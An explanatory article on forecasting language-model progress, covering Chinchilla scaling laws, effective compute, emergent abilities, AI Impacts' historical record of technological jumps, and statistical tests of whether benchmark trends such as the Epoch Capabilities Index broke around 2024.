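# Forecasting language model progress, and how hardware or software breakthroughs could break its trends

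## What the steady trends are and what would count as a break

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers build one by feeding an enormous quantity of writing to a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. These models have improved along fairly regular curves, and most forecasts extend those curves. A break is a departure large enough to make the extension clearly wrong. Progress could break upward because of a new kind of chip or training method, or downward if money or electricity ran short. To recognise a break, a forecaster has to know what the curves measure and how far progress normally strays from them.

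### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Two choices settle most of the total: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of training tokens D (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A standard approximation links them:

C ≈ 6ND

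For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared this estimate with a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The ratio between the two ranged from 0.99 to 1.10.

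The same paper contains the best-known scaling law, a fitted formula that says how a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and computing power grow. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted one equation to their final results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss, L, measures prediction error as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of human writing. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B scale these penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

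Hoffmann and colleagues reported the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and textbook accounts as recent as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still give these values. But Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, extracted 240 data points from a published chart and found that the formula with these constants fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as a member of Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and rounding had made the fit worse. Besiroglu and Erdil's team instead found E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. At the scale of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the DeepMind team built to test its findings, the old constants imply an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio the DeepMind team used.

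Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the scaling law with the corrected constants puts its loss at about 1.97. Only 0.16 of that is above the floor, the loss that scaling cannot remove. Ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and data, would reduce the 0.16 to about 0.10. The trend is steady in the sense that each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor.

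The fit is much less reliable far outside the data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the rival fits disagreed by a factor of between 14 and 146 over how much compute a given loss would require. Some of that spread comes from imprecise optimisation in the standard method, but better optimisation does not eliminate it. On a synthetic data set, two fits that both came within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of 75.

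The Chinchilla formula also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A reasoning model is then trained through reinforcement learning, by trial and reward, to work through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), these later stages have begun to use as much compute as the first, or more. The formula is still the clearest example of a steady trend, but it describes a shrinking share of what developers do.

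### From prediction error to skill

People use models for what they can do, which loss does not measure directly. In GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models of different sizes, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers stayed below 1% for every model under 6 billion parameters, then reached 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, use this case to show that an abrupt gain in a skill can happen alongside a smooth fall in loss. They compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a small part of what a model does, so performance on it can change sharply while the average barely changes.

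Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose an answer is correct only if all 20 of its tokens are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time succeeds on about 1% of questions. At 90% per token it succeeds on 12%, at 95% on 36%, and at 99% on 82%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) derive the general form in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. If the chance of a right token is e^(−L), where L here is the loss above its floor, then accuracy on an answer of T tokens is e^(−LT). Since L falls as a power of compute, accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute makes a steep S-curve. The derivation assumes that tokens are independent, which they are not in real answers, so it explains little beyond the curve's general shape.

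Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in small models, appears in larger ones, and could not have been predicted from the smaller models' results. They have long disputed whether such abilities exist. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that the apparent jumps come from the scoring. When they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a measure that gives partial credit for each correct token, GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic became smooth, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). The survey also gives an example that complicates their argument. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000, so partial credit smooths the curve partly by rewarding answers that nobody could use.

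Other evidence suggests that scoring does not fully explain the jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) includes three text-generation tasks where performance still jumps under every available metric, including those that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval begins to improve only once loss drops below a threshold, even when measured by the probability the model assigns to the right option.

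For a forecaster, whether a rise is truly sudden matters less than whether its timing could have been predicted. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports the most encouraging result on this question. Earlier studies had often plotted only about five models across many orders of magnitude. With many more models, performance on four supposedly emergent tasks followed smooth S-curves, and the researchers could often forecast the turning point from models that scored barely above chance.

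Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, report much less encouraging results. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, was noisy, showed no trend, or rose sharply along a curve that is hard to extrapolate. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both tested, and found three whose trend changed with the details of the set-up. Their data come from only two projects, and they allow that better measurement may reduce some of the irregularity. Keeping the training data the same already seems to help. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) in which loss tracked ability well under that condition. But developers change their data from one model to the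 next, so outside forecasters can rarely rely on it.

A forecast can therefore be accurate about loss and still be far off on a particular skill, so a surprise in one skill is weak evidence that the underlying trend has broken.

### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Three things drive the trend. Developers spend more money on computing, and better hardware performs more operations per dollar. Together, these two determine training compute. The third is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute.

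Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It combines all three trends, and their growth rates multiply. Genewein and colleagues put annual growth at about 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms, which gives 11.25x, and they round this down to 10x to be cautious. All these inputs are uncertain, especially the algorithmic rate.

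Researchers put a single improvement on the same scale by estimating its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. The Chinchilla result is an example that required no new hardware or extra money. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. With ten times the budget, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) converts the switch into a compute-equivalent gain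 of 1.75x for models the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4x at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM.

A compute-equivalent gain is thus specific to a scale and a goal. The 20-tokens-per-parameter recipe minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers deliberately depart from it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. They train a smaller model for longer because it will be cheaper to run.

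The three factors also reinforce one another, so it is hard to separate their contributions. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) lists several of the links. Software that spreads work over many machines lets developers use more hardware, and faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner. A breakthrough in chips might therefore increase training compute immediately and speed up algorithmic progress later.

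### Two yardsticks of capability

Effective compute measures the input to language model progress, and two measures of the output recur throughout the debate. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The technique comes from exam statistics. It assumes that each model has one hidden ability and treats each benchmark score as an S-shaped function of that ability. Fogelson and colleagues note that an index Ho and colleagues (2025) built this way correlates strongly with the logarithm of compute. A steady yearly gain in points therefore corresponds roughly to multiplying compute by the same factor each year.

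The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon is much shorter at the higher rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, put the best systems at just over two hours of software work for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Newer models have since passed both marks. The horizon has grown by repeated doubling, so forecasters usually quote its doubling time.

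The choice of metric can create or hide an apparent break. Scores on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100% have to flatten near the top, however much the models improve. Fogelson and colleagues show that the same progress can continue in a straight line if one counts how many times the error rate has halved. They estimate that each halving takes roughly 90 times as much compute under the original Chinchilla constants; the corrected constants would make it nearer 50.

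### Jumps and changes of slope

On a logarithmic plot, steady growth is a straight line. A jump is a one-time gain that lifts the line, after which progress continues at the old rate. A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in that rate. Either counts as a break if it is large enough to make extrapolating the old trend clearly wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, so effective compute grows 15x a year. Then someone discovers a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 15x. Once developers adopt it, effective compute jumps to where the old trend would have put it a year later. Growth afterward is still 15x a year, so effective compute stays one year ahead of the old trend and the slope does not change.

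This suggests a common unit, years of progress at the previous rate:

years of progress = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

For the ECI, the number of years of progress is the extra points divided by the usual points per year. For the time horizon, it is the extra doublings multiplied by the usual doubling time. At the illustrative 15x a year, the switch to Chinchilla's recipe would count as about six months of progress at PaLM's scale and less than three months at GPT-2's. These figures need to name the trend they are measured against, because a 15x breakthrough is one year of progress at 15x a year but two and a half years at 3x a year, the rate for algorithmic progress alone.

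The table extends the example to changes in slope. In the last row, spending stops growing, and training compute grows only through hardware improvements of 1.5x a year.

| Illustrative event | Yearly growth afterwards | Effective compute relative to the old trend after 1 year | After 4 years | Position after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method worth 15x | 15x | 15x | 15x | 1.0 year ahead |
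| Algorithms go from 3x to 6x a year | 30x | 2x | 16x | 1.0 year ahead |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5x | 0.3x | 0.008x | 1.8 years behind |

Faster algorithmic progress takes four years to match the one-off breakthrough, and after that its lead keeps growing. In the first year, it raises effective compute to only twice the old trend, a difference that is easy to miss when equally good fits of a scaling law can disagree by 14x or more at long range. Even a large jump is ambiguous at first, because one year of data isn't enough to tell whether it was a one-off.

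The scaling law gives some idea of which discoveries would cause a jump and which would change the slope. A method that cut A and B in half would produce a jump, because its compute-equivalent gain would be the same at every scale. A method that raised the exponents α and β would gain more as models got larger, so its advantage would keep widening as compute grew each year, which is a change of slope. Hoffmann and colleagues urged future researchers to aim for larger exponents. A real improvement can combine both effects, as Chinchilla's recipe did, with a gain that grew from 1.75x to 4x with scale.

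### Forecasting, foresight and planning by the trend

Forecasting assigns probabilities to outcomes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting methods into statistical ones, most commonly trend extrapolation, and judgmental ones, such as expert surveys and prediction markets. Foresight is organised work by institutions to prepare for several possible futures, typically through workshops and scenario planning, without having to decide which is most likely. Brundage similarly argued that a model of AI progress that gave a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate would help policymakers, even without dates.

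Extrapolation is poorly suited to forecasting breaks because it relies on data from the old trend, and a new paradigm has not produced any data yet. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, but say this is no reason to dismiss them. Forecasters can still roughly estimate the probability of a break of a given size, and institutions can prepare for one before that estimate is precise.

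A ministry might expect from the trend that a dangerous capability will arrive in four years, and need three and a half years to pass a law and staff a testing body. If progress jumped ahead by one year, the ministry would be six months late. The faster algorithms in the table would bring the date forward to a little over three years, with hardly any warning in the first year. If spending stalled, the capability would take about seven years, and the testing body would be half idle for much of that time.

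The source of a break matters as well as its size. Suppose a rule applies to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. After a 15x gain in algorithmic efficiency, a developer could match an older model at the threshold with a fifteenth of the compute, so the rule would not apply to the new model. After a hardware breakthrough, the threshold would still correspond to the same level of capability, but many more developers could afford to train models above it.

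Even without a break, progress could follow a range of paths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts in which the largest training runs could use 125 times more compute by 2030, while methods become two to six times more efficient each year. Over four years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 81, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the illustrative rate of 15x a year. The report treats paths from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible and finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

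## The historical record of sudden jumps in technology

To estimate how likely a break in AI progress is, one can count how often other technologies have had one. The main attempt is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2020) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its researchers wanted a baseline rate of jumps in technology in general, which they could then raise or lower for reasons particular to AI.

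### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly, then looked for historical data on some of them. They also had to choose what to measure. Progress in cotton gins, for instance, could mean pounds of cotton ginned per worker per day, or the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans and deaths from syphilis.

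AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. At each data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and worked out how many years of earlier progress the new point contained. They then subtracted the years that had actually passed:

size of jump = (progress since the last point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last point

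If a measure had been rising by 2 a year until five years ago, when it stood at 600, and it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. A technology that stands still for a century and then catches up to its earlier trend all at once has a jump of zero years.

AI Impacts counted only jumps of more than ten years, and called those of at least a hundred years large. A researcher then labelled a jump robust if they judged it a clear departure from an established trend. This step matters because when data are sparse or irregular, a new point can fall far from the best guess even if nothing remarkable happened.

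| | All jumps over 10 years | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that produced them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* describes each of the ten events in the last column. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987.

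The measured size of even a robust jump can depend on the curve used for the earlier trend. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the growth rate of warships had been increasing, so their trend was closer to a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

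### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

The clearest large jump is in the energy of explosives, usually measured as the kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, from gunpowder to the Second World War, this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. That increase was about eleven doublings, which would have taken some 5,500 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses its own data points and estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 if the trend is a straight line or leaves out early gunpowder.

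On a rough comparison, the jump disappears when explosive energy is measured per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with development included. TNT cost a little over $10,000 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, and the nuclear estimate relies on a figure a pilot gave an admiral just before take-off.

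Penicillin, though celebrated, produced no jump in any trend that AI Impacts could measure. American factories began mass production between 1942 and 1944, and reported syphilis cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years. Yet the largest sudden change in cases, in 1944, equaled only four years of progress at the earlier rate. The sharpest drop in deaths, equal to five years of progress, came around 1940, before the United States had enough domestically produced penicillin to treat ten people.

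The older treatment explains part of this. A year of arsenic and bismuth injections cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, while an early figure for penicillin was 85%. But the old course was long and toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients completed it, whereas penicillin took about eight days. Penicillin was an enormous improvement for patients, but so was the earlier arsenic drug Salvarsan, introduced in 1910. The evidence is weaker for cases than for deaths, because the data on cases begin only in 1941.

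### Where the jumps occurred

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measured. Sixteen tracked a feature that people may want but that isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These sixteen trends had 32 of the 39 large jumps. Six others tracked something closer to a product's main purpose, and none had a large jump. Six is a small sample, but the pattern gives some reason to expect a broad index of language model ability to move more smoothly than a score on one skill.

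A possible reason is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and find many small ones. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this explanation for the contrast between energy per kilogram and energy per dollar.

Some jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. In 1919 two pilots made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. That put the speed record for transatlantic military deliveries 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been roughly as fast as liners since 1903, but they could not fly far enough to compete. Once they could cross the ocean, sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record at once. A forecaster could have predicted this jump by tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from Atlantic crossings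 alone.

Jumps also often began a change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts saw a fairly sharp change in that rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The 1987 superconductor was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum working temperature, and progress then sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. AI Impacts calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should think it more likely that progress will stay fast.

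### Chess and image recognition

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. For chess, AI Impacts used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which rates programs by their results against one another. AI Impacts notes in *Historic trends in chess AI* that the best program's rating rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, which makes a four-year jump in 2008 stand out. Part of that jump was an artefact, because the association moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead.

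This regularity made chess unusually easy to forecast. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the best programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this success as an exception among AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year, though no program on the Swedish list had a higher rating than the best human until 2006.

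The image-recognition trend is much weaker evidence. In the annual ImageNet contest, every program mislabelled at least 25% of the pictures in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet, a neural network, cut the error to 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates the gain at three, four or six years of progress, depending on whether the trend is in the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. Only two annual contests preceded AlexNet, the minimum AI Impacts accepts for a trend, and they are too few to show which version is right.

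### Why the raw share is too high

AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so its 32% figure is not the chance that a technology picked at random has a large, robust one. Its researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong cases, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They describe the figure as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

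In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each one, he judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps. That gives 4 in 50, which he rounded to about 10%.

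The guess of one third has a little support from an AI Impacts researcher, who replied that the project had examined eight of the fifty technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. The same researcher warned that some of Sempere's entries are whole fields, such as robotics, where a jump somewhere is likely even if any single technology rarely has one. Sempere's sample is also less rigorous because he relied mostly on his own reading of Wikipedia and measured no trends. About 10% is a better starting point than 32%, but it is still a guess. Sempere raised it to 30% for AI and admitted that he had no principled way of doing so.

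### Arguments about a jump near human-level AI

AI might not follow the base rate of sudden jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written by early 2018, reviews the reasons for expecting a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. AI Impacts found none of them convincing, though it treated the question as open.

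One argument for sudden jumps comes from human evolution. Humans are close to other hominids in evolutionary time but far more successful at science and technology, so a small change in design may have produced a huge gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that natural selection did not select for skill at science or technology. If it had, it might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. AI developers do aim for such skills, and their models have so far progressed through many intermediate levels of ability, which fits the reply. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

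If a larger brain is the main difference between humans and their evolutionary relatives, then adding hardware to an AI system near the human level might bring disproportionate gains. But if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using a great deal of it, and no inexpensive jump would remain. Scaling laws support this counterargument for prediction error, which falls smoothly as compute grows, though they are weaker evidence against a steep rise in a particular skill.

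If intelligence depends on one simple insight that researchers have not yet found, finding it would bring a large jump. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple things before, and few of them caused jumps. This answer relied on a base rate that AI Impacts called extremely low when it had verified around five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020 it had counted 63 events and acknowledged that jumps were more common than it had thought, which weakens its answer. Alternatively, researchers may already have the key idea in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and mainly need more hardware. In that case progress would more likely be gradual.

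The main argument against a jump is that AI performance depends on data, chips and hundreds of details of training, so one discovery should change it only a little. AI Impacts finds this idea intuitive, but its own data fit it poorly. Basic physical measures, which should depend on the fewest parts, had about one jump per trend, compared with 4.6 for features of products like ships and buildings. Nuclear weapons are a different kind of counterexample, because steady effort can't smooth out progress towards something nobody knows is possible. Physicists generally thought them impossible until a few years before 1945, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the discovery came after the weapons were already worth building.

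Machines may pass the human level gradually, because people vary widely in skill. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. This weakens the argument that the human level is a threshold for sudden change because a machine slightly better than people could suddenly replace them.

Several of these arguments may be about speed rather than discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the older case for a sudden leap can also support very fast but continuous progress. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, draws the same distinction. Fast progress along a predictable curve would leave institutions little time to respond, but it would not break the trend.

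### From ships and bombs to software

A better program can run immediately on machines that people already own, whereas ships and bridges take years to build and each one has to be built separately. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, would play at a rating of about 3,000 on an ordinary 1997 computer, well above Kasparov's level. With that program, beating him in 1997 would not have required a supercomputer.

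AI Impacts argues that easy copying of software does not create a jump by itself, because a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse and just as widely copied. But if a much better method did appear, it could spread quickly on existing hardware.

The historical method also works badly for a technology that improves this fast. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one reader imagined a secret AI project costing a trillion dollars when the largest existing one cost about $100 million. At the growth rate of training compute used in the comment, that 10,000-fold increase amounted to slightly less than four years of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it as a sudden jump.

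The same holds for effective compute. At the illustrative growth rate of 15x a year, a ten-year jump would require a gain of more than 500 billion times. Even a gain of about 2,250 times, as large as the one from chemical to nuclear explosives, would equal less than three years of growth. A jump of one or two years could still upset a government's plans, but AI Impacts left jumps of that size out of its count, so its data can't be used to estimate how common they are.

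The estimated chance of a sudden jump depends on whether forecasters count years or new records. On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies a chance of roughly 0.4% over four years. But AI Impacts also found that such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. If developers set five records a year, for example, they would have twenty chances in four years, and the probability of at least one jump would be about 25%. Counting records may suit software better because developers revise it every few months, but each revision may also be a smaller step than a new ship or bridge. The historical data do not settle which method is right. Correcting for selection might cut either estimate by about two-thirds, which is a small change compared with the roughly sixtyfold difference between them.

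## Benchmark records: has the trend in language models already changed?

Language models have improved faster since 2024 than before on both main measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The evidence is strongest for programming and mathematics, and public scores up to late 2026 do not clearly show a second break. The benchmark record for language models covers only a few years, but developers release new models every few weeks, so it can reveal breaks much smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted.

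In an earlier statistical study, *Power laws in speedrunning and machine learning* (2023), Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla concluded that sudden large improvements in machine learning were unlikely, though they could not rule them out. They began with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, and found that improvements in the world records follow a power law. Their forecasting model treats each game as a variation on a common pattern, so it can use data from other games when a game has few records. It predicted new records better than assuming no improvement, and it also beat a simple baseline on machine-learning benchmarks.

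That finding is about the size of individual improvements. The slope can still rise if records of ordinary size arrive more often, so detecting a change in slope requires a different test.

### How to tell a new slope from a jump

The usual method compares two descriptions of the same scores. One is a straight line, score = a + bt, where t is time. The other lets the line bend once, at a date T:

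score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The score rises by b points a year before T, when the last term is zero, and by b + c points a year after T. A computer tries many dates for T and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors (RSS).

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting c to zero gives the straight line back. A fair comparison therefore has to penalise the extra flexibility. Two standard scores do this, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

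AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of fitted constants, which is two for the straight line and four for the bent one. Lower scores are better. With 17 points, the bend has to reduce the first term by more than 4 to improve the AIC and by more than 5.7 to improve the BIC. Both criteria still somewhat favour the bent line, because picking the best bend date from thousands gives it more freedom than the single constant counted for that date.

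Suppose an index has been rising 15 points a year, and the trend line predicts 165 for the newest model, which scores 171. Six points at that pace is 0.4 years of progress, so the model is almost five months ahead of the trend. Suppose also that the previous best model, released six months earlier, scored 157.5, exactly on the line. These two scores are consistent with several futures, and no test on the day the newest model comes out can show which one will happen.

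| What happened | Score at release | Best score 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky result, and the old line continues | 171 | 172.5 | 180 |
| A jump, then 15 points a year as before | 171 | 178.5 | 186 |
| A jump, then 20 points a year | 171 | 181 | 191 |
| A new slope of 27 points a year | 171 | 184.5 | 198 |

The last row assumes that all 13.5 points gained since the previous model reflect a new pace. If models typically land within about five points of their trend, a forecaster can tell the first row from the last after the next release. The two middle rows are harder to tell apart because they differ by only 2.5 points after six months and 5 after a year. A forecaster would need several more models to know whether the jump had also changed the slope.

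### The 2024 acceleration in the ECI

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI ran this comparison on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 that set a new high score and tried 5,000 break dates. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, an increase that Epoch rounds to 90%.

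The bent line scored better than the straight one by 5.2 on AIC and 3.4 on BIC, which implies that the bend removed roughly 40% of the squared error. Epoch then resampled its data 2,000 times with replacement, and the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. A similar exercise gave 90% ranges of 6 to 11 points a year for the old slope and 13 to 18 for the new one. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3.1x, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

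The ranges are wide partly because the estimates depend heavily on a few early models. Only six of the 17 record-setters came out before the break, and four of those six came out within fourteen weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022. Few benchmarks cover models that old, and the range for DeepMind's Gopher, the earliest, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch reports that leaving out everything before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

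A more serious limitation is that the two halves of a bent line have to meet, so it cannot represent a jump. Any jump in 2024 would have shown up as extra slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this restriction and compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data available up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This method scores curves on how well they would have forecast, rather than on how well they describe the past, as AIC and BIC do.

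On three of the four measures Epoch tried, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started at a higher level in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several continuously accelerating curves fit almost as well, and Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

Epoch AI updated the two trend lines with data up to 1 September 2026. Reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models had gained 6. When the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

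A forecaster would have needed time to recognise the break from the same data. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, scored 136.6 in September 2024. That was above the older trend's 132.6 but within its 90% range for a new model, which reached 137.7. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December, well outside the range. Something had clearly changed, but it could have been a single jump. To test that possibility, the next table starts from o1's score and adds progress at the old pace.

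| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Score if o1 had been only a jump | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 144.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 149.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 152.1 | 10.4 |

In March 2025, the jump explained the record almost perfectly. The difference did not clearly exceed the usual scatter until about the end of 2025, a year after o1. Even that timing makes the forecaster's task look easier than it was, because the old trend and its range come from a 2026 version of the index and include models released after o1.

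The acceleration may also be largely limited to programming and mathematics. Epoch notes that the three measures that sped up (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) all concentrate on these subjects. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, so both fields are well suited to the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The agreement between the three measures is therefore weaker confirmation than three unrelated tests would give.

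The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models must write working machine-learning code in at most five attempts, without outside tools. Developers have not focused on such restricted conditions, which may be why progress did not speed up. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

Scores since 2024 have followed the new trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, scores 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. The trend value is 165.3, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian trade-press article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*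 (2026). That is faster than Epoch's 14 points a year, but within Epoch's first estimate of 13 to 18 for the period after the break.

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. But he argues that the company's unreleased internal models do not fit this pattern.

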